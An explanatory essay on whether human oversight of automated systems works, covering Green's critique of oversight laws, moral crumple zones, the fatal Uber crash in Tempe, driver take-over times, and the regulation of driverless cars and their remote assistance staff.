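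### Forty-one policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world on how people should oversee government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, and many follow Article 22 of the GDPR. Fourteen others stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and ten of these concern American tools that predict reoffending or child neglect. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that a person understands the algorithm, can disagree with it and also weighs other information.

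Green thinks all three approaches fail. A rule against solely automated decisions has no effect on the many public systems where an official already signs the decision, and it tempts agencies to add a token signature elsewhere. Giving officials discretion helps only if they overrule the system in the right cases, and he concludes from the research that they mostly overrule it in the wrong ones. Nobody has defined "meaningful" involvement, and explanations meant to support it can make people trust wrong outputs more.

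Green's second criticism builds on the first. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges may use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but it allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing if they exercised discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use scores that may not change any sentence, and the court's worries apply to every sentence the scores do change.

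Agencies can also switch between praising the algorithm and praising the human check, depending on what they need to defend. Austria's employment service promoted its system for profiling jobseekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

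In these cases, officials used human oversight to defend doubtful software, but Green has no comparison that could show how many agencies would have given up the software without that defence. His criticism also fits the GDPR better than the AI Act. Under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement removes a decision from the scope of Article 22, whereas a provider that adds an overseer under the AI Act must still manage risks, check its data and test for accuracy.

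### Justify the system first

Green would reverse the burden of proof by presuming that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. He doesn't want to abolish human review or ban all algorithms.

The agency would first have to justify in writing using the algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses entirely, including police use of facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would ask how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far it can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

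| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Green's proposal doesn't always lead to more human involvement. When a trustworthy algorithm makes a decision that needs little discretion, Green accepts light supervision but warns that too much could make the decisions worse. Wherever people and the algorithm will work together, the proposal requires the agency to test the combination before launch and monitor it afterwards.

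The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the council's approval.

The impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act is a much weaker version of this, because public bodies do not have to prove that their oversight arrangements work or get anyone to approve them. A council could still approve a bad system, but its members would at least have evidence about the reviewers when they voted, and they would find it harder to blame the reviewers later.

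### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, and the readings they had suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Yet managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the pipe where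 the accident began.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, the pilots pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. This aircraft still had the old ones. Elish adds that software now does most of the flying, while American rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft.

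Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects to accounts that consider only those mistakes. She limits her claim to how the public and the press assign blame, which may differ from how courts do, and she gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. People are more likely to blame the operator when an accident makes headlines at once. Soon after the 2018 Uber crash, for example, the local police chief raised the possibility of charging the safety driver.

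Misplaced blame can also leave the fault uncorrected. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The crew had passed steering control from one station to another without realizing it, because the notice on the screen was too small for them to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. It agreed to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones only after surveying its crews.

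### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues think regulators often fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work. A regulator in this trap notices that software lacks judgement, adds a person to supply it, and expects to get the best of both. But people and machines affect each other's work, and together they can make errors that neither would make alone.

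Crootof and colleagues would require regulators to say which of nine roles a person is meant to fill, because each role calls for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions only needs to understand them. A person can also be there just to slow a process down, for example by approving stock trades that software would otherwise complete in millionths of a second. A "liability sponge", whose role is to take the blame, only has to be present. They suspect that many people now in the loop are "stand-ins", there mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risks.

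Critics argued that the 2021 draft of the AI Act made nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The provider had to design for oversight, while the organisation using the system (the deployer) only had to follow the instructions. The final Act corrects much of this, since Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers and support them, but the provider and the deployer still have separate duties. Critics also warned that a long list of things an overseer must be able to do could overload her and make it easier for her employer to blame her, for example for not pressing a stop button, and this criticism still applies.

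### "Warm bodies" and "humanwashing"

Crootof and colleagues use "warm body" to mean someone who stays in the process to keep her job, whether or not she improves the results. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) uses the phrase more broadly, for anyone whose presence is symbolic, and applies it to the EU's AI Act, GDPR and Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove posts automatically but requires qualified staff to take part when users complain. According to the essay, a review this late may not always repair the harm.

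The Verfassungsblog essay also questions the assumption that human mistakes are safer because they are more familiar. Lawmakers who believe this may protect poor human practices from better automated ones. Its proposal is modest: common definitions of oversight, intervention and review across EU law, and evidence about when human involvement works.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. The "loop" comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the machine. A person can join this circuit, for example to steer a remote robot. A system that refuses a loan has no such circuit. A bank told that its new software has "a human in the loop" still doesn't know what that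 person sees, when she can step in or whether stepping in changes anything.

Those are good questions for any buyer to ask, but the legal part of the argument is weaker. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people lose all GDPR protection once a human takes part in a decision. This overlooks their other rights over their data and the requirement that the human's part be meaningful. The paper also criticises the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive for excluding systems in which a person played a role, which would have given companies a reason to claim that a person was involved. The EU withdrew that proposal before it became law.

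### A hospital buys a system

Suppose a hospital receives 400 referral letters a day from family doctors, and 20 of them describe patients who need an urgent appointment. The staff who sort the letters overlook one urgent case a day. A software firm offers a system that sorts the letters by itself but overlooks two urgent cases a day, so the hospital would normally turn it down.

The firm then suggests that a doctor, Ilse, approve every result. The hospital gives her two hours a day for this, or 18 seconds a letter. At that speed she catches one in ten mistakes, though the hospital assumes she will catch nine.

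| Arrangement | Urgent cases overlooked per week |
|---|---|
| Present staff | 5 |
| Software alone | 10 |
| Software and Ilse, as the hospital expects | 1 |
| Software and Ilse, in practice | 9 |

Ilse's review makes the software slightly safer, but patients are worse off than before because the hospital would not have bought the software without her. Critics of oversight rules therefore only need to show that buyers expect too much of reviewers, even if reviewers add no mistakes of their own.

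Her presence also gives the firm less reason to test for rare mistakes, since she is supposed to catch them, and the hospital may take her signature as proof that she does. In the United States, the law can strengthen this effect. Crootof and colleagues wrote in 2023 that software that gives recommendations to a health professional usually escapes review by the Food and Drug Administration if the professional can check the basis for them. This depends on how the developer intends doctors to use the software, not on whether they check. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked with officials to make sure it qualified as decision support. In the EU, having a reviewer is less useful for avoiding regulation, because under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

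Suppose a woman with cancer waits four months for an appointment because the software marked her letter as routine. Ilse signed the form, and under the firm's contract, doctors make the final decision. In the United States, according to Crootof and colleagues, a doctor who accepts a wrong automated diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer, though the law is unsettled. By contrast, the maker of IDx-DR, which diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor, carries malpractice insurance. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that liability-limiting contracts distance AI companies from the harm their products cause, and proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. If the hospital replaces Ilse with another doctor who has 18 seconds for each letter, it will keep missing nine urgent cases a week.

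The patients may be less careful too. In-Mind points out that people can trust an AI system more because a doctor approves its results, even if the results are no better. A woman who is told that a doctor has checked her letter has less reason to call to ask why she is still waiting.

### Someone to appeal to

Supporters reply that without a duty of oversight, the hospital could run the software alone, and a patient who suspected a mistake might find nobody able to correct it. This worry is realistic, since Crootof and colleagues observe that where the law doesn't address human involvement, organizations tend to remove people from the process to save money and time. YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, including 5.7 million that software had flagged. Full automation can go very badly, as it did when Michigan accused people of benefit fraud without human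 review.

This is a good reason to keep humans involved, and Green doesn't propose removing them. But it supports a right to appeal more than a duty to monitor. A patient who appeals needs someone who will reread her letter and can move her appointment. The GDPR's right to human intervention provides roughly this for solely automated decisions with serious effects, and it would remain even if the EU repealed Article 14 of the AI Act. Green also doubts that appeals are enough, because people must first be harmed and then have the knowledge and means to complain. Regular checks of a sample of letters would do more for a patient who doesn't know that her doctor called her case urgent.

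The reply also doesn't address the effects on buying and blame. The hospital could deal with both and still keep Ilse by judging the software on its own results, counting only the corrections that a trial shows she makes, and accepting responsibility for how little time it gives her. She could then handle appeals without making the system look safer than it is. Most of the false-assurance criticism is thus an objection to relying on untested oversight, and it gives the hospital no reason to dismiss a reviewer who has proved useful.

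One part of Green's argument would hold even if reviewers caught every mistake. He considers police facial recognition unjust no matter how accurate it is, because it extends surveillance, and a perfect reviewer would only make the technology easier to defend. People who share that view have to argue for a ban, because better oversight would not address their objection.

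## Can a driver take back control in time?

A driver overseeing an automated car may have only a few seconds to prevent a crash. Her chances depend largely on whether she is already watching the road or the car must first alert her.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental system, which did all the driving along a fixed route. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake.

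The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that filmed the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did | Operator's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detected Herzberg; the system classified her as a vehicle | Down |
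| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Down |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Reclassified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would continue along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | Down |
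| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | On the road |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Switched off as the operator turned the wheel | On the road |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators had occasionally encountered them.

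Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was meant to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber had programmed the system not to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before the impact. In that time, a car travels 3.6 metres at 65 km/h and almost 3 metres even at 50 km/h. Nobody can hear a sound, look up, understand the scene and stop a car within that distance. Uber's design could work only if the operator saw the danger before the system detected it.

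The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator probably could have taken back control in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before it hit Herzberg, about 74 metres from the point of impact. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. An attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

But Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants 35 years earlier.

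According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely watched the recordings of the operators.

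Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road. With the factory system active and no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, a standard Volvo also either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

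Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a prison sentence of at least a year, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash but chose to watch a show. However, Uber had removed almost everything that might have compensated for an inattentive operator.

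### How long people take

Researchers usually study take-overs in a driving simulator. The simulated car drives itself along a motorway while a volunteer reads or uses a phone. A tone then signals the volunteer to take over, for example because two crashed vehicles are blocking the lane. The researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to turn the wheel by more than 2 degrees or press the brake pedal by more than 10%.

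*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean take-over times for different groups and conditions, and the average of these means was 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers 98 metres in that time. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Because the standard deviation was calculated from means, it understates how much individual drivers differ.

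Holding a device delays a driver's take-over more than thinking about something else does. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to take-over time on average, during which a car at motorway speed travels another 48 metres. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no clear effect on take-over time, though they could still make the response worse. Zhang and colleagues recommend against using handheld devices when an urgent take-over request is possible.

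Response time also depends on how the car alerts the driver. In a handful of studies, people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, which someone looking at a phone can easily miss.

Drivers also took over about a second faster the second time they did it. This probably makes the published average times too short, because in many experiments the same people took over several times within an hour or so, while a real driver might not receive an urgent request for months.

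A long take-over time doesn't always mean that the driver is slow, because people who have more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The average of 19.79 seconds came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter take-over times went together with harsher braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. The hurry may not have caused those crashes, because people respond fastest in the most dangerous situations.

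It is uncertain how well these numbers apply to real roads. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and volunteers in a simulator know they can't get hurt. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compares the simulator results with 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers, and calculates that the reported take-overs took just 1.14 seconds on average.

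### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

Suppose 95 out of 100 drivers take 2.5 seconds to respond and the other five take 12.5 seconds. If a carmaker allowed 7 seconds, more than twice the average of 3 seconds, the five slow drivers would still respond too late.

Real take-over times follow a similar distribution, with most drivers responding quickly and a few taking much longer. Wang and Zhou (2026) report in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that Eriksson and Stanton found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A car at 130 km/h travels more than 900 metres in 25.7 seconds.

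The reported means also leave out participants who never responded, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They warn that crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results therefore cannot show how much time is safe.

Other researchers have nevertheless recommended specific amounts of time, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds in a review of 100 articles by Liang and colleagues. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds, but some researchers who tested that figure doubted it was enough. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time exceeded the typical take-over time by 6 seconds on average. Drivers need this margin because they still have to deal with the problem after they touch the wheel.

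Allowing much more time also has a drawback. If a car calls its driver long before she can see any reason for it, she may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long this driver will need in this situation and then add a margin. That could help someone who is holding a phone or driving in heavy traffic. But researchers don't yet agree even on the effect of traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they had to deal with other vehicles, while the review of 51 studies associated heavier traffic with shorter times. No prediction will help if the driver has collapsed, so the car also has to cope when nobody responds.

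### What the car does if nobody responds

International vehicle rules already require this of some cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for type-approval of automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes them as among the first systems on the market that let a driver safely hand over control. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

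While the system is active, it must handle every situation, including its own failures. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a take-over request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". If she has been watching a film on the car's built-in screen, the film stops automatically. She then has a limited time, the transition phase, to take control. If she doesn't, the car must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping on the hard shoulder or, if the situation requires it, in its own lane.

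One of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss gives 10 seconds as an adequate time for a driver to take back control. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in that time. If it then brakes fairly gently, losing 4 metres per second of speed every second, it needs another 163 metres to stop. To give the driver the full 10 seconds and still stop before an obstacle, the car would need warning of it more than half a kilometre in advance.

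A car can easily warn the driver well before a motorway exit, because the exit is on its map, but it cannot give early warning when a truck 80 metres ahead loses its load. Even the long-range radar on Uber's test car reached only 180 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in five seconds.

So a take-over request cannot protect anyone from a sudden hazard, and Regulation 157 doesn't rely on one to do so. If only hard braking can avoid a collision, the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre itself. The driver can override the system at any time, but the car has to be safe even if she never does. Uber's system did the opposite and withheld braking so that the operator could act.

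The manoeuvre does not remove all the risk, because a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. It also protects people only when the driver fails to respond, not when she responds badly. A driver who wakes up, grabs the wheel after three seconds and swerves into the next lane may put the car in more danger than if she had stayed asleep.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to record interactions between the system and the driver. After a crash, investigators can check whether the system signaled the driver to take over and how long she had to respond. This should make it harder to blame her for a crash she could not have prevented.

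### Systems that need constant supervision

The driver of a Level 2 car has to keep watching the road, which is harder than waiting for a request to take over. The car often doesn't warn her when it makes a mistake, because it hasn't detected the problem. A separate United Nations regulation, No. 171, sets minimum safety requirements for Level 2 systems and states that the assistance must not impair road safety or the driver's control of the car.

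Wang and Zhou studied how such take-overs happen on real roads. They collected 16,446 twenty-second recordings from 364 drivers, each centred on the moment the assistance switched off. They selected the 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle, and left out those in which the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 50 metres behind another and closing in at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 5 seconds. In 78.5% of the cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

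The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, because even when a driver reacts promptly, the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have taken off enough speed. If nobody brakes, the car in the example will be 40 metres away after one second, with 4 seconds left before a collision. In the cases that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. A supervising driver therefore needs enough time to react and for her reaction to take effect.

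The recordings also contain some evidence that supervision is useful. Wang and Zhou examined 749 safety-critical cases more closely, and in 43% of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or was represented wrongly. Wang and Zhou could not determine why, but in at least some of these cases the driver may have seen something the system had not.

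However, their data can't measure how often supervision fails, because they include only the occasions when drivers took over. A driver who was looking at her phone and never noticed the danger may be missing from them. Accident investigators examine some of these cases. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on the automation were among the causes of two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and in Culver City, California, in January 2018.

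### Cameras that watch the driver

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers develop better ways to sense whether the driver is paying attention and to alert her when she isn't. Most replied with plans or described work already under way.

Uber adopted this idea after the Tempe crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, its cars had a camera that alerted operators if they looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

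In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. If such a camera had sounded an alert after 3 seconds, she would have heard it repeatedly. The last alert would have come about 3 seconds before the impact, which might or might not have given her enough time to look up, recognise Herzberg and brake. The report to the supervisor could have mattered more, because her 26.5-second glance happened more than 23 minutes before the crash.

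Private drivers have no supervisor, so if they ignore the alerts, the car itself has to respond, for example by slowing down and keeping the assistance off for the rest of the trip. If drivers can silence an alert by glancing up for a moment, they learn to do that instead of watching the road continuously.

A camera can also check only where the driver's eyes are pointing, so it can miss that someone looking straight ahead is thinking about work. Liang and colleagues consider gaze a strong predictor of how late a driver will respond, but note that poor light or an obstructed view can interfere with the cameras. Methods that try to measure a driver's mental state directly, for example through heart rate, are still at an early stage.

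### What a car can reasonably ask of its driver

A take-over request is a workable form of oversight if the car stops safely when the driver does nothing, because a slow or sleeping driver then causes a delay but usually not a crash. If the car would hit someone without the driver's help, its designers are relying on a person to do something that people do unreliably. A generous take-over period is therefore no substitute for a safe automatic stop, known as a minimal-risk manoeuvre, even if the period suits the average driver.

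The car needs automatic braking for dangers that develop within a second or two. The driver may still react in time if she is watching, so there is no reason to remove the brake pedal. But nobody should count on her reaction when deciding whether the car is safe enough to sell.

Constant supervision can work as an extra safeguard, as long as the car monitors the driver's attention and can brake by itself. Supervision becomes less reliable as the car improves, because drivers pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Carmakers therefore can't assume that a Level 2 system's safety will improve as much as its error rate does.

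Drivers are better suited to decisions that don't require a reaction within seconds. They can leave the system off in heavy snow, take over before they reach confusing roadworks, or stop using it after it has twice braked for no reason. Most of these decisions draw on things a driver may know before the car's sensors detect them.

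## Control of cars that have no driver

A driverless taxi has no driver to answer a take-over request. Engineers, remote staff and public authorities control it instead, and most of them never see any given trip. Article 14 of the AI Act does not directly bind the makers of such cars, although critics often cite the cars as proof that it demands the impossible.

### Why Article 14 does not apply to cars

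Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as well as those of their own product law. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains, tractors and, since July 2026, machinery. The software that drives a car can count as a high-risk AI system, but Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from almost all of the Act.

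The 2026 amendment rewrote Article 2(2) but kept this exemption. In the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, only three parts of the Act fully apply to Section B products: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. The rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) apply only once vehicle law has adopted the Act's requirements.

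The Act can still influence vehicle law. According to *Recital 49* in its preamble, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules under the EU's vehicle laws. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, so this duty doesn't require the Commission to consider making taxi companies appoint competent overseers.

Taking a requirement into account is also weaker than applying it. Under the recital, the Commission is to respect the technical features of each sector and not interfere with existing approval and enforcement. The Commission could therefore consider Article 14 and conclude that a reliable automatic stop protects people better than a human monitor. In March 2025, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found no draft vehicle rules adapted to the Act.

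Oddly, Article 60a lets member states allow road tests to check whether a car meets Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, which the car doesn't have to meet. Suitably qualified people must effectively oversee the tests. For most other high-risk systems, testers must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. Article 60a leaves out this condition, which is sensible for cars because some driving decisions, such as a turn into oncoming traffic, can't be reversed.

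Article 14 will apply to some AI used on roads. Annex III lists safety components used to manage road traffic, so from December 2027 a provider of AI that controls traffic lights will have to design it for human oversight.

### Approval before the first trip

Type-approval is the main control over driverless cars in the EU. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving vehicles that drive themselves in a defined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in a car park. As adopted in 2022, it covers only small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. Member states still decide where and how approved vehicles may run, including as taxis.

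The regulation allows a remote worker to assist the car but not to drive it. The manufacturer must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

No manufacturer could prove this by test driving alone. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, it would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take more than eight years, and any major software change during that time would raise doubts about the earlier results.

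Manufacturers therefore prepare a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car avoids people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. It would have to show that the sensors detect a pedestrian in the dark, that the software predicts her path, and that the brakes stop the car in time. The evidence can come from simulations, test tracks and real roads.

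Before the crash in Tempe, Uber could not have shown that its software predicted a pedestrian's path. A safety case would have required Uber to state what it expected the software to do when someone crossed outside a crosswalk. But the manufacturer writes its own safety case, and neither the manufacturer nor the authority can ask for evidence about a situation that nobody has thought of.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation is built around the safety case, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists cars, buses and trucks among the vehicles it covers. The forum also adopted parallel rules for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According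 to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel rules require a system for managing safety within the company, testing (virtual, track and road), and monitoring after launch.

UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so the new one does not apply yet. Sidley points out that the draft sets no single performance threshold, so two authorities could judge the same safety case differently. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

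### A supervisor in Germany, a company in Britain

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires "technical supervision" by a person who can switch off the automated driving during a trip and authorise manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the whole trip.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and a driverless bus could pass only by crossing a solid line. The bus must stop safely, propose a way round, and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. She can then authorise the manoeuvre, but the bus must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. The bus must also stop safely if it loses the connection to her.

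Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on companies. The government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the trip. The Act's safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime for a company. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

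The British approach partly answers Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. The company that designed the driving software is responsible for it, so it is harder to shift the blame to a remote worker. When a car is driving itself, the Act also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences.

### How remote assistance works

In early 2026, seven American companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. The truck company Aurora compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Aurora's staff can suggest how to deal with an unusual road closure but can't steer or brake the truck.

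The most detailed account is in Waymo's letter. Waymo is Alphabet's robotaxi company and runs a large driverless service in the United States. Suppose one of its cars finds a removal van blocking a narrow street:

1. The car sends a question, such as whether it can pass on the left. It may ask even if it could confidently continue without help.
2. A computer assigns the question to a free agent who is certified to answer questions of that type.
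3. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment. If a cyclist is approaching, it waits or rejects the path.
5. The agent becomes available again and may next help a car in another city.

The exchange takes a matter of seconds, and the car keeps control throughout. It usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers.

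A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes through a video link, so any delay adds to her reaction time. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. If the longer delay applied in both directions, a braking command would reach the car half a second after a pedestrian stepped into the road, even if the remote driver reacted instantly. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that time. Delay matters less for an agent who only gives advice, because the car brakes by itself.

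Some companies allow limited remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 16 km/h. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 3 km/h, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

### How much help the cars need

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 vehicles. The number of cars on the road per agent is lower, because some cars are always charging or parked. Waymo keeps its exact ratios secret. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

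Waymo has too few agents on duty for them to be driving the cars or watching every trip. By Waymo's figures, 70 agents are on duty around the clock, which provides 11,760 hours of work a week. Divided among 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 1 minute and 46 seconds per ride.

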